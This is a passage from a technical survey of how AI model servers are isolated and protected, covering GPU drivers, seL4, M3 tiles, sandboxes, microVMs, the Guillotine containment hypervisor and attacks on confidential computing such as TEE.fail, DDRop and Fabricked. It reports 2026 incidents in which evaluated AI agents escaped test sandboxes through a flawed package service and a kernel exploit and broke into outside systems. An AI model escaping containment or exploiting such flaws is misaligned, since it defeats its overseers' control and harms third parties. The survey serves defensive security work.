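The same approach could contain a GPU on an inference server. If the GPU and its driver had their own virtual machine, the flaw in GPUBreach would give the attacker control of that virtual machine's kernel, but not the kernel that runs the server. The attacker could still read the weights and users' prompts or change the results, because the GPU needs the weights and prompts in its virtual machine to compute answers. The main benefit is that the operator can keep the network card in a different virtual machine, so stolen weights would have to leave through a path that the attacker doesn't control.

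Each virtual machine usually contains a complete operating system, which is a lot of code to place around one driver. *Composite Enclaves* (Schneider, Dhar et al., 2020) instead puts each driver in an enclave, a region of memory that the processor shields from the operating system. An application then must trust only the drivers and devices it uses. In Arm's TrustZone, by contrast, an application that needs only a keyboard must also trust the camera driver, because the secure operating system contains both. For simple peripherals, the prototype needed about 2,500 lines of driver and firmware code. In a separate test with a GPU-style accelerator, switching between programs took about 4,900 processor cycles, up from 4,700.

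Feng and colleagues object to moving a whole accelerator driver to the trusted side because the driver is large and complex. In their design, the driver, the AI framework and the compiler all stay untrusted, and a small monitor makes the essential security checks. They also replaced the IOMMU's checks with ones suited to accelerators, which read memory in large regular blocks. On an FPGA prototype, this reduced the performance overhead from as much as 20% to almost zero and added less than 1% more hardware. The design leaves a smaller trusted base than moving the driver would, but it needs new circuits in the accelerator, so operators can't add it to GPUs already in a data centre.

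### seL4 and the limits of its proofs

A microkernel takes driver isolation further by removing almost everything from the kernel. It keeps programs apart and controls how they communicate, while drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs. The best-known example is seL4, to which Davidad proposes adding NVIDIA's drivers. The version that Klein, Andronick and colleagues verified in *seL4* had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, a tiny fraction of the size of Linux.

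The central proof shows that the C code does exactly what a formal specification says, a property called functional correctness. According to seL4's developers, this rules out whole classes of common errors, including buffer overflows. Further proofs show that the specification enforces integrity and confidentiality, which seL4's documentation defines as preventing unauthorized writing and reading, respectively. On some processors, a separate tool also proves that the compiled program matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. If an altered compiler like Thompson's inserted a back door into the kernel, this check would fail.

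Not every build of the kernel has all these proofs. The table shows the position on four platforms, according to seL4's *Verified Configurations*.

| Processor type and platform | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (Sabre Lite) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V (HiFive) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm (Jetson TX2) | Yes | In progress | Not yet |
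| 64-bit x86 | Yes | No | No |

Many AI servers use x86 processors, which seL4's proofs cover least. The proofs don't cover the IOMMU or the kernel's start-up in any verified build. Server processors have dozens of cores, but seL4's builds for multiple cores are unverified, according to its list of known caveats.

The proofs also depend on assumptions listed in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The assembly code, about 1,200 lines of boot code and the management of the processor's caches must all be correct. People have reviewed these parts by hand. The hardware must work as the formal model predicts and must not have been tampered with. A Rowhammer attack on the kernel's memory would break that assumption, and the proofs would then guarantee nothing. The confidentiality proof covers leaks through the kernel's stored data, but not through timing.

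For an AI server, the proofs' most important assumption is that only the processor accesses memory directly, or that any other device with direct memory access (DMA) behaves properly. An ordinary driver running outside the kernel can't break the kernel's security, but the driver of a DMA device can, because it tells the device which addresses to use and the processor's memory protection doesn't apply to the device. The developers conclude that such drivers "can and must be formally verified" for the kernel's proofs to hold.

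For a GPU, someone would first have to write a formal description of how the GPU and its firmware respond to every command that could affect memory, then prove that the driver never sends a command that makes the GPU write outside its permitted area. Davidad expects this work to take little effort with AI. But the proof would hold only if the GPU follows its description, and a GPU with malicious firmware could ignore the driver and write anywhere.

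A proof that the kernel always sets the IOMMU's tables to keep the GPU away from the kernel's memory would protect the kernel from stray writes, whether or not the driver and the GPU were correct. This would still require trust in the IOMMU hardware, and x86 servers would also need the missing integrity, confidentiality, multicore and start-up proofs. But it is probably a smaller project than verifying the GPU driver, because it doesn't require a full account of NVIDIA's hardware. A verified driver would matter more to someone who trusts the GPU but worries about driver bugs.

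### M3: a communication unit for every tile

The IOMMU restricts devices, while a separate mechanism in the processor restricts programs. M3, a research platform developed in Dresden, uses one mechanism for both, the trusted communication unit (TCU). Its chip consists of tiles, each holding a processor core, an accelerator or memory. A network on the chip connects the tiles, and a TCU sits between each tile and the network.

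At first no tile can communicate with any other. A small operating-system kernel, running on its own tile, sets up the permitted channels by writing entries in the TCUs. An entry can let a tile send messages to one particular receiver, receive messages, or access a particular area of memory elsewhere on the chip. Each TCU enforces its entries in hardware, without relying on software on the tile it guards. If a compromised accelerator tries to access memory for which it has no entry, its TCU blocks the request.

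In *A Trust-minimized Platform for Secure AI Accelerator Integration*, Pauls, Haas and Verma added an AI accelerator to M3. They built a wrapper around it because accelerators from outside suppliers rarely support M3's protocols and their inner workings are often secret. The wrapper contains a TCU and a very small processor core that translates between the accelerator and the operating system. The accelerator can use only designated parts of the tile's 128 kB memory, and everything that enters or leaves the tile passes through the TCU.

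A voice assistant for a home server illustrates the idea. One accelerator turns speech into text, and another works out what the user wants. The first can access the microphone but not the calendar. The second receives the text but never the recording, so an attacker who takes it over still can't access the recordings.

To measure how much chip area the TCU takes up, Pauls and colleagues laid out an 11-tile chip for a 22 nm manufacturing process. The chip covers 10.28 mm², and more than half of that is memory. The TCU takes up 7.7% of the AI accelerator's tile. In other tiles, its share ranges from 0.4% for a memory interface to 33.4% for a small input and output tile.

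These figures come from a chip layout, and the paper reports no attacks on the design. The accelerator performs only 32 billion operations a second, and a data-centre GPU is tens of thousands of times faster. The TCU might take up an even smaller share of the area next to a large GPU, but it would have to check far more traffic without slowing the GPU down, which the paper doesn't test.

### TeeM3: taking the kernel out of the trusted base

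In M3, the kernel can change every TCU's entries, so whoever controls the kernel can read any tile's data. *TeeM3* (Asmussen, Haas and colleagues, 2026) removes this power with two additions to the TCU.

The first is exclusive memory regions. The TCU guarding a block of memory stores a list of address ranges and the tile that owns each one. It blocks requests for each range from every other tile, including the kernel's. A separate root-of-trust tile, which starts before the kernel, controls the list. It also erases a region before another program can use it, and signs reports about the software each tile has loaded.

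The second addition lets a program lock its tile, after which the kernel can only propose changes to the tile's channels. The TCU freezes the affected channel until the program has inspected and accepted the change. This stops the kernel from secretly redirecting messages to a tile it controls.

The kernel can still reset a locked tile, because otherwise a crashed program could occupy it forever. The kernel could therefore kill a program and put a malicious one at the end of the old channel. To prevent this, each TCU counts how many times its tile has been reset, and a channel stops working if the count has changed since the kernel created the channel.

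Asmussen and colleagues report that the trusted hardware is 1.8 times smaller than M3's and the trusted software is 3.42 times smaller. Both figures apply to confidentiality and integrity. Availability still depends on trusting the kernel, which can reset a tile or refuse to set up a channel.

The hardware figure compares the two designs' FPGA logic, about 39,000 lookup tables (the FPGA's basic logic elements) against 69,100. The saving comes from replacing the kernel's processor core in the trusted base with the much smaller core in the root-of-trust tile. The comparison leaves out the core that runs the protected program, although the program has to trust that core too. If both sides include one of the prototype's mid-sized cores, the factor falls to about 1.4.

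The software figure counts compiled instructions, 72,587 for TeeM3 against 248,308. TeeM3 has more lines of source code, up to 112,824 against 70,588, because it uses only a small part of the large libraries it includes. Compiled instructions are the fairer measure because they leave out code that the program can never reach, but anyone auditing the source would first have to work out which parts of the libraries are used.

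The added checks slowed access to main memory by less than 1.5%, even with all 16 exclusive regions in use. Access to another tile's fast internal memory slowed by up to 20%. This could matter for AI accelerators, which rely heavily on such memory. In three tests with accelerators, the total overhead was below 5%.

Those accelerators encrypted and hashed data, and none ran an AI model. The prototype was an FPGA with eight processing tiles running at up to 100 MHz, and it is intended for devices such as industrial robots and cars. For data-centre servers, Asmussen and colleagues suggest adding similar locks and counters to the IOMMU, but they did not build this.

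Attacks such as Spectre extract secrets through a core that attacker and victim share, so they don't work between tiles, where each protected program has its own core. But the tiles still share the on-chip network and the main memory chips, and leaks through those need other defences. The design also does not address Rowhammer, which a TCU can't stop by checking addresses because the attacker accesses only permitted rows.

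### What a contained accelerator can still do

Pauls and colleagues say that a malicious accelerator in M3 stays confined to its tile. A program that never uses the speech accelerator therefore doesn't have to trust it, because the accelerator can't reach that program's memory. Their list of components that must be trusted still includes the accelerators in use, along with the kernel tile, the operating system, the on-chip network and the TCUs. The voice assistant, for example, has to trust the speech accelerator because the assistant sends it recordings and acts on the text that comes back.

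The TCU does not block wrong results from an accelerator that uses only the memory and channels it was given. For example, a speech accelerator could return "eleven" when the user asked for an appointment at ten o'clock. TeeM3 has the same limit, because it treats everything inside a protected tile as trusted.

The accelerator can also misuse what it receives. It could keep parts of a recording in its tile's memory, or hide a few bits about the speaker in the punctuation of the text it outputs. The TCU would pass that text to the second tile as a normal message. This is Lampson's problem of leaks through a legitimate channel. Isolation still limits where the bits can go next. In this example, they would need a route from the second tile to the outside world. On an inference server, that route already exists because the accelerator's permitted output goes to users.

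The trojan that Warnecke and colleagues built would work unchanged inside an M3 tile. It replaces weights as they enter the accelerator's computing circuits, after they pass every memory check, and its wrong answers leave through the approved channel. Catching it requires comparing those answers with the results of the same computation on a machine the attacker doesn't control.

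## Sandboxes and virtual machines for model workloads

Most operators can't redesign a server's chips, but they can choose how to confine the software that runs on them. The two kinds of software to confine are the model server and code that a model writes. The model server holds the weights, uses the accelerators and runs continuously. Model-written code, such as a script to analyse a user's spreadsheet, usually runs briefly and needs no accelerator, but often nobody reviews it before it runs.

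Sandboxes and virtual machines both depend on system calls, which are requests to the operating system's kernel for something a program can't do itself, such as opening a file or sending data over a network. A sandbox restricts what a program can access. Sandboxes differ in where they handle system calls. Suppose a model has written a short program that opens a file called sales.csv.

### One file request, four boundaries

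In a container, the request goes straight to the host's kernel, which runs the whole server. The kernel gives the container a restricted view of the machine, so the kernel looks for sales.csv among the container's own files, checks the permissions and returns the data. The boundary holds only if the kernel has no exploitable flaw within the program's reach and the restrictions are set correctly. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for AI agents, warns that a single kernel vulnerability is enough for an escape.

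gVisor, a sandbox developed at Google, adds a substitute kernel called the Sentry, which runs as an ordinary program on the host. The Sentry intercepts the request and handles it in its own code, written in Go, a language that prevents many memory errors. A separate process, the Gofer, controls access to files. According to Edera, which sells a competing product, the Gofer in current versions gives the Sentry handles to permitted files and folders. The Sentry then uses a handle to open sales.csv through the host's kernel.

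To take over the host, an attacker would normally have to compromise the Sentry and then exploit the kernel through the limited set of system calls that the Sentry can make. The boundary therefore depends on the Sentry, the Gofer, the filter that limits those calls and the kernel code that handles them. The extra layer slows the workload somewhat. In a healthcare deployment described in *Caging the Agents* (2026), gVisor added about 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection, which hardly matters when the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond.

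A small virtual machine, or microVM, runs its own complete kernel. This guest kernel receives the request for sales.csv and, if the data isn't already in its memory, reads it from a virtual disk. A program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, imitates the disk by reading the data from the host's storage. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the guest kernel gains control of only the guest. To reach the host, the attacker needs a flaw in the monitor, the processor's virtualisation features or the part of the host's kernel that manages them.

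Firecracker, Amazon's microVM monitor, emulates only a few devices, which leaves less code to attack. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a system for running AI agents, uses Firecracker because it starts in a few hundred milliseconds, fast enough to give every job its own virtual machine. Kata Containers puts a container inside a lightweight virtual machine, so operators can keep using their container tools.

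On a dedicated machine, the request goes to that machine's kernel. An attacker who exploits the kernel controls the whole machine, but no other customer's work is on it. The boundary between customers consists of the network switches, the shared storage, the management controller, and the operator's procedure for erasing the machine and checking its firmware before somebody else uses it. The MegaRAC flaw gave attackers a way across such a boundary. A dedicated machine is wasteful for a program that runs for three seconds, but costs little extra for a large model server that would fill the machine anyway.

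### Measured differences between products

In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) installed five sandbox products on one Linux server with their default settings. In each sandbox, they ran a trivial command 100 times and then a data-analysis script 100 times, and counted the distinct system calls the sandbox's software made to the host. They also ran 28 probes to see which details of the host were visible from inside.

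| Product and engine | Type | Different host calls, light and heavy task | Calls the filter permits | Host details leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e2b (Firecracker) | MicroVM | 13 and 13 | 55 | 0 |
| microsandbox (libkrun) | MicroVM | 22 and 25 | No filter | 0 |
| arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor) | MicroVM | 5 and 8 | Filter on 32 of 33 threads; number unknown | 1 |
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 33 and 41 | 84 | 2 |
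| daytona (runc) | Container | 57 and 62 | No filter | 10 |

The filter limits what an attacker can do after taking over the sandbox's own software. An attacker who compromised Firecracker's monitor could still make 55 kinds of system call to the host. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a microVM sandbox for coding agents, argues that code in a microVM can't reach the host's kernel, which is true of the code's own system calls but not of calls made through a compromised monitor.

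Products of the same type also differ. microsandbox uses a virtual machine but has no filter to limit an attacker who compromises its monitor. daytona starts its containers in a privileged mode that turns off Docker's usual filter, and operators can change this only by editing the source code. Self-hosted e2b had kept the same default Firecracker version for 399 days.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov did not try to break out of any sandbox, and their threat model leaves out attacks between customers and leakage through shared hardware. They found no published vulnerabilities for libkrun, but also no public testing programme or academic study that might have uncovered any, so they treat its security record as unmeasured.

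### How agents left test environments in 2026

In July 2026, two AI companies disclosed that agents had reached the internet from environments meant to block internet access, then broken into other organisations' systems. The agents were taking tests of their hacking ability, without the safeguards that the companies use in their products.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to how the test machines were configured. The machines had internet access because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner, although the prompt told the models they had none. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model gained access to real systems. The models used an open connection, so these cases are not evidence of how well the sandbox would have withstood an attack.

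At OpenAI, both the configuration and the isolation failed. The agents ran in containers with no direct internet access, but they could use an internal service that supplied software packages, and they exploited a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet. The container boundary couldn't block this route because the operators had deliberately allowed traffic to the service.

Agents also gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted their sandbox. In a later run, agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to escape a container and take over the machine beneath it. A shared kernel makes this kind of failure possible, though faster updates might have prevented this one.

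OpenAI now requires virtual-machine sandboxes for high-risk code. It also restricts network access separately at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster, and it has removed the package service from that environment. The new sandboxes make kernel escapes harder, but on their own they would not have closed the route through the package service, because code in a microVM with access to that flawed service could still have escaped.

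### Why accelerators weaken the boundary

A model server needs a GPU as well as files and a network, which exposes much more of the host to it. In a container, its GPU requests go to the driver in the host's kernel, so isolation also depends on the driver being correct, and GPUBreach showed that NVIDIA's was not. Most of these requests use a general-purpose system call whose meaning depends on the driver, so a filter that can only allow or block whole system calls can't separate the harmless requests from the dangerous ones.

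An operator can instead give a virtual machine direct control of a GPU, which is known as passthrough. The driver then runs in the guest, and the host relies on the IOMMU to stop the GPU from accessing host memory. But passthrough can rule out the smallest monitors. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes experiments that had to contain self-spreading agents. The experiments used QEMU, a much larger monitor than Firecracker, partly because some of the virtual machines needed GPU passthrough.

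Customers who take turns on one GPU also share its memory, which exposes them to LeftoverLocals and Rowhammer attacks.

#### A flaw in NVIDIA's container software

Containers need extra software to use a GPU, and this software can fail even when the kernel's isolation works. NVIDIA Container Toolkit makes the host's GPUs and driver files available inside a container. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in it, CVE-2025-23266. The flaw was in helper programs that run while a container starts, and it let an attacker run code with elevated permissions. The Hacker News' *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Flaw Allows Privilege Escalation on AI Cloud Services* (2025) called it a severe threat to managed AI cloud services. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates it critical, at 9.0 out of 10.

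Red Hat's *CVE-2025-23266* describes the vulnerability as less serious because an attacker must already have some access inside a container and can't exploit it over the network. These limits offer little protection to a cloud company whose customers supply their own containers, since each customer already has this access. As of 18 July 2025, CISA knew of no exploitation but rated the potential technical impact as total, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266*.

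Version 1.17.8 of NVIDIA's toolkit and version 25.3.1 of its GPU Operator fix the flaw, and Fidelis Security's *CVE-2025-23266* tells companies to install them. If both the container and the toolkit had been running inside a virtual machine, an attacker who escaped the container would have needed another exploit to get out of the virtual machine.

#### Dividing one GPU among several users

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature, available on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs, reduces sharing by splitting a GPU into as many as seven instances. NVIDIA says each instance has its own processors and its own path through the memory system, including ports on the chip's internal network, cache banks, memory controllers and memory address lines. A customer who overloads one instance's cache or memory therefore shouldn't slow down the other instances.

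The instances still share the card's firmware and its PCI Express connection to the server. NVIDIA describes instances communicating with each other over PCI Express, so that path lies outside the partitions. Customers who use containers also share the driver in the host's kernel. An operator can divide an instance further into "compute instances", but Thunder Compute explains that these share the instance's memory, so customers who distrust each other need separate GPU instances.

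MIG's separate memory controllers should make it harder for one customer to flip bits in another's data, because neighbouring rows of memory would usually belong to the same customer. But MIG would help against GPUBreach, which worked through the attacker's own page table, only if the hardware enforced the partition after translating the address. NVIDIA calls MIG instances "fully isolated", but a manufacturer's claim is weaker evidence than a test that tries to break the isolation. MIG also doesn't help with a model that needs several whole GPUs.

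### Guillotine: a hypervisor for hostile models

Ordinary hypervisors are designed for guests that might be malicious, but they share processor cores with those guests. In *Guillotine*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) proposed a hypervisor for models that might study their surroundings to escape. They worry that such a model could use the traces a hypervisor leaves in shared caches and other parts of the processor to learn how the hypervisor works.

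Guillotine therefore has separate "model cores" and "hypervisor cores", each group with its own caches and main memory. No wiring connects the model cores to the hypervisor's memory. The hypervisor cores can pause a model core, read and change its memory, erase traces left in its circuits, or cut its power. They can also stop the model from creating new executable code, which is meant to prevent it from rewriting itself.

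The model can't operate a network card, disk or GPU directly. To query a database, it writes the request to a small area of memory it shares with the hypervisor, then signals a hypervisor core. The hypervisor examines the request and, if it is acceptable, operates the network card itself, places the reply in the shared memory and signals the model core. Each permitted route is called a port, and the hypervisor can record or alter anything that passes through it. The hardware limits the rate of the model's signals so that they can't overwhelm the hypervisor.

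A separate detector, which Mickens and colleagues leave unspecified, looks for misbehaviour. The system has six levels of isolation:

1. Standard: the model can use its ports under the normal restrictions.
2. Probation: the hypervisor restricts some inputs or outputs, or records more.
3. Severed: the model loses all its ports, but its cores stay on so that people can examine it.
4. Offline: all cores lose power, and switches physically disconnect the network and power cables.
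5. Decapitation: the system damages the cables, so somebody must replace them before a restart.
6. Immolation: fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the hardware and the equipment that supports it.

Seven administrators control the isolation level. Any three can tighten it, but relaxing it takes five, which makes it harder for a model to escape by persuading one or two people. The hypervisor can tighten the level by itself but can't relax it. The hypervisor cores and the administrators' console exchange regular signals, and the system goes offline if these stop.

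#### What exists and what critics doubt

Guillotine is a design in a workshop paper, with no prototype or measurements. It uses separate cores with separate wiring to prevent leaks, which ordinary processors don't provide. Some other ingredients of the design already exist, including Apple's restrictions on executable memory and formally verified kernels such as seL4. *Governed MCP* (2026), a later paper on controlling agents, wrongly describes Guillotine as running on commodity processors, with custom chips as a future step.

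GPUs are a practical difficulty because only the hypervisor can operate them, so at least part of the GPU driver would have to run on the hypervisor's side. Mickens and colleagues want the hypervisor to be small and formally verified, and a full GPU driver is neither. Feng and colleagues' approach of leaving the driver untrusted and checking only its critical requests might help, but the hypervisor would still have to process a stream of GPU commands for every answer. Mickens and colleagues accept that Guillotine would cost more to run than an ordinary server, but do not estimate how much.

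*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that securing a hypervisor against a highly capable attacker may be more feasible than it first appears, because hypervisors exist to isolate virtual machines and a lightweight one could be formally verified. This supports the case for Guillotine's hypervisor, but not for its detector, which is also in the trusted base. If the detector misses a model's bad behavior, the hypervisor will keep passing the model's messages. Administrators can still intervene, but they need some other reason to suspect a problem.

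Commenters on *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor* (Schneier, 2025) raised other objections. One argued that any channel able to carry useful information can also carry hidden information. Guillotine does not fully solve this problem, but its hypervisor can record and restrict outgoing information. Another wanted the model kept off all networks and shielded from radio signals, which would be safer but would rule out an online service. Guillotine is designed to keep the model usable while allowing quick disconnection.

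The physical measures work only while the model is confined to the hardware they control. If somebody has already copied the weights elsewhere, flooding the data centre leaves that copy intact. The more drastic measures also destroy evidence that investigators would need. The "severed" level cuts off the model but preserves its memory, so it is probably the most useful response to an uncertain alarm.

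## Encrypted execution and remote attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects a program from the server it runs on, while sandboxes and virtual machines are meant to protect the server. This matters to an AI company that rents hardware, because an ordinary hypervisor can read all of a virtual machine's memory, including any weights stored there. With a TEE, the processor blocks the hypervisor and the host's operating system from accessing the program's memory. The company still has to trust the processor's maker, but not the server operator's software.

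*Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos et al., 2022) divides processor trusted execution environments (TEEs) into those that shield a single program, such as Intel's SGX, and those that shield a whole confidential virtual machine, including its operating system, such as AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX.

*FABRICKED*, by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, lists what a customer of SEV-SNP has to trust: the processor hardware, its microcode, the firmware of a small security processor on the same chip, and the software inside the virtual machine. The customer does not have to trust the hypervisor or the motherboard's boot firmware. Vaswani and colleagues add the infrastructure that issues a certificate to each chip and publishes the latest good firmware versions, because anyone checking a TEE remotely relies on both.

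### From encrypted memory to a released key

Suppose an AI company wants to run its model on a rented AMD server without showing the operator the weights. It uploads the weights in encrypted form and keeps the decryption key on its own premises. The key reaches the server in five steps:

1. The security processor starts before the main cores and runs only firmware that AMD has signed. It later sets up a table in main memory that records the owner and permissions of each 4 KiB page.
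2. The processor encrypts whatever the virtual machine writes to main memory and decrypts it on the way back, using a key that the hypervisor can't obtain. It also consults the table on each access, which stops the hypervisor from overwriting the virtual machine's pages.
3. As the virtual machine loads, the security processor hashes its initial contents. This hash is called the launch measurement, and it changes if the operator adds a back door to the software.
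4. The virtual machine asks for an attestation report. The report contains the launch measurement and carries a signature that traces back to a secret fused into the chip during manufacture. A certificate from AMD lets an outsider confirm the signature.
5. The company's key server checks the signature and compares the launch measurement with the expected value. If both are right, it sends the decryption key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine, which then decrypts the weights.

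The server therefore holds only ciphertext until it passes the check. The operator can still switch off the virtual machine, so these steps don't protect availability.

### Adding the GPU

The confidential virtual machine has to pass the weights to a GPU, and the operator controls the PCI Express connection between them. NVIDIA extends the protection to the GPU by encrypting these transfers and fusing a private signing key into each GPU during manufacture, which the GPU uses to sign attestation reports. An NVIDIA service checks the GPU's report and the CPU's launch measurement against reference values before the owner releases the key to the weights. On servers with B200 and B300 GPUs, the protection covers up to eight GPUs and encrypts the links between them.

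Besides the GPU, this design requires the customer to trust the Intel or AMD TEE, the operating system in the virtual machine and NVIDIA's full driver. GPUBreach exploited unchecked assumptions in that driver.

NVIDIA measured the slowdown from encrypted execution by running Qwen 3.5, a language model with 397 billion parameters, on a B300 server with Intel TDX. Throughput fell by 2.0% to 7.5% with prompts of 1,024 tokens, and by 1.0% to 3.6% with prompts of 8,192 tokens. According to NVIDIA, the extra delay in sending each piece of work to the GPU is often the larger source of overhead, and it affects small pieces most. These are a vendor's figures for one model on one server, and the serving software included changes made for encrypted execution.

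### Taking the host CPU out of the trusted base

Most accelerator TEE designs, like NVIDIA's, rely on a TEE in the CPU. *SoK: Analysis of Accelerator TEE Designs* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 designs and found that 42 do so. A flaw in the CPU's TEE can then undermine the accelerator's protection too. Two designs avoid this dependence by giving the accelerator everything it needs to protect itself.

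IPU Trusted Extensions (ITX), from Microsoft and Graphcore, is a set of experimental additions to Graphcore's IPU, a chip for AI workloads. A separate security chip on the same board gives each device its identity, signs attestation reports and controls the start and end of each protected job. The owners of the model and data encrypt them before sending them to the host. The host passes on ciphertext it can't read, and encryption engines on the IPU decrypt it at the full speed of the PCI Express connection.

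The IPU keeps its working data in about 900 MB of on-chip memory, so an attacker can't tap a connection to separate memory modules. A protected job also takes over the whole IPU, which removes the side channels that come from sharing a chip with other users' jobs. But a language model with eight billion 16-bit weights needs 16 GB for the weights alone, and holding them on-chip would take at least 18 IPUs. The prototype doesn't encrypt the links between IPUs or protect the connection to the security chip, so someone with physical access could attack either. Vaswani and colleagues say that future chips could fix both problems.

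ITX relies on the compiler to translate the model correctly. When several parties train a model together, each can compile it separately and check that the results match. This would expose a compiler that one party had tampered with, but not an altered compiler like Thompson's if every party had installed it.

*ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) protects an existing Huawei accelerator, the Ascend 910A, by changing its firmware and software instead of its circuits. The accelerator removes the host's access to the memory it is about to use, then decrypts the model and the user's data. It encrypts the results before the host can read them. It also checks the list of operations before running them, because a hostile host could insert one that copies the weights out.

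Ascend-CC, a paper from Huawei and ETH Zurich, describes the trusted base as only the accelerator. That still includes a lot of software, because the accelerator's control processor boots a minimal Linux kernel. The paper criticises ITX for needing extensive hardware changes and for not supporting interactive work with current AI software. One Ascend 910A, the accelerator used in the paper's tests, can't hold a model with 70 billion parameters.

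| Design | What the customer trusts besides the accelerator | Reported slowdown | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs with a CPU TEE | The CPU and its TEE firmware, the virtual machine's operating system, the GPU driver, the attestation service | 1.0% to 7.5%, running a 397-billion-parameter model | NVIDIA, the vendor |
| ITX | The security chip on the board, the compiler, the AI framework | Under 5%, training standard neural networks on a development board | Microsoft and Graphcore, the developers |
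| Ascend-CC | No part of the host | 0.028% for a model with 8 billion parameters, 0.91% for one with 125 million | Huawei, the vendor, with ETH Zurich |

The slowdowns were measured on different workloads, so they don't show which design is fastest. Slalom, a scheme for checking computation, relies on the CPU's TEE and treats the accelerator as untrusted, the opposite of ITX and Ascend-CC.

### Repeated ciphertext and a stolen attestation key

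Early versions of SGX, made for personal computers, could protect up to 512 MB of memory. According to Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *Poster: TEE.fail*, Intel adopted a weaker kind of encryption for servers to protect up to 1 TB. The new encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same memory location always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can't decrypt the ciphertext, but can see when a value repeats at that location.

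Repeated ciphertext can be enough to reveal a key. Some signing programs fill a small table with precomputed values, then look up entries in an order that depends on the secret key. An attacker who records the ciphertext of each entry as the program fills the table can recognise the entries when the program later reads them, and work out the key from their order.

TEE.fail, which Chuang and colleagues disclosed in October 2025, broke confidentiality in this way. They placed an interposer, a circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module, in servers with DDR5 memory and recorded the traffic. They spent under $1,000 on equipment that earlier work had priced at about $170,000, mostly by buying second-hand. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system to steer the right data to the monitored module.

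Researchers recovered the key that an Intel machine uses to sign its attestation reports, even though Intel's checks rated the machine as fully up to date. With the key, they could sign a report for any software on any computer, including software running with no protection at all. Extracting the key from one machine therefore made attestation unreliable for everyone who accepted reports signed with it.

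The forgery also undermined GPU attestation. The researchers ran a language model chat service outside any TEE and passed NVIDIA's checks by presenting a genuine NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own. This worked without breaking the GPU because the customer relies on the CPU's report, which the researchers could forge, to know that the GPU that signed the attestation is the one doing the work. ITX and Ascend-CC don't depend on a CPU report, so this forgery wouldn't affect them.

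AMD's newest server processors have a feature that hides a confidential virtual machine's ciphertext from the hypervisor, but not from a device on the memory bus. Chuang and colleagues used such a device to extract signing keys from a virtual machine on one of these processors.

### Old data that still decrypts

Server memory encryption also lacks freshness, the assurance that data read from memory is the version written most recently. If an attacker replaces a block with an older copy of it, the old copy decrypts correctly and the processor cannot detect the change. This breaks integrity, and an attacker who can change the right data may then break confidentiality too. Freshness would require a protected record of the latest version of every block, and chip makers left it out so that encryption could cover the large memories of cloud servers.

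The Battering RAM attack exploited this weakness in 2025. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built an interposer for less than €50. It behaves normally at first, then redirects requests for protected memory to locations the attacker controls, which lets the attacker corrupt encrypted data or replay old versions of it (The Hacker News, 2025). The attack worked on SGX and SEV-SNP, but only in servers with older DDR4 memory.

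DDR5 sends memory commands in a different format that blocks this redirection. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to leave old data in place, using an interposer that drops chosen writes without the processor detecting it. The parts cost $159, and the interposer runs at full speed, unlike the TEE.fail equipment, which had to slow the memory bus down.

The most serious results were on Intel TDX. When the trusted firmware prepares a new page table for a virtual machine, it writes empty entries to clear the old contents. If those writes never reach memory, the table keeps entries the attacker left there, and the attacker's own virtual machine can then access any physical address.

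De Meulemeester and colleagues used this access to switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, with a 50% chance of success on each attempt. Debug mode let the hypervisor copy the victim's memory in readable form. They then restored the original settings, so the victim's attestation status looked unchanged. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, but even repeated checks would probably have missed this attack.

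They also overwrote the launch measurement of a virtual machine they controlled, so that it passed attestation as someone else's trusted software. If the rented server in the earlier example had used TDX instead of SEV-SNP, the AI company's key server would have sent the decryption key to the attacker.

TDX's optional mode with stronger integrity checks blocks the debug attack but not the forged measurement. Turning it on therefore better protects virtual machines that are already running but leaves key release exposed. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effects were more limited on AMD's SEV-SNP.

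### Attacks through software alone

Fabricked, which Schlüter and colleagues at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026, needs no physical access. AMD builds its server processors from several smaller chips, joined by an interconnect that routes requests to memory and devices. The motherboard's boot firmware configures part of this routing, even though SEV-SNP treats that firmware as untrusted. The security processor is supposed to lock the settings and detect bad ones.

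Fabricked combined two flaws. Altered boot firmware could skip the requests that make the security processor lock the interconnect's settings, and the interconnect routed some of the security processor's memory requests by rules meant for devices. Schlüter and colleagues used these flaws to misroute some of the security processor's writes, including those that set up the table of page owners. SEV-SNP still reported a successful start, although the table no longer kept the hypervisor out. The hypervisor could then read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory, turn on debug mode after attestation, and forge attestation reports.

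The Fabricked attack worked every time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. It requires control of the boot firmware, which the cloud provider has by default. An outsider might gain that control through a management controller, since the MegaRAC flaw allowed a remote attacker to alter firmware.

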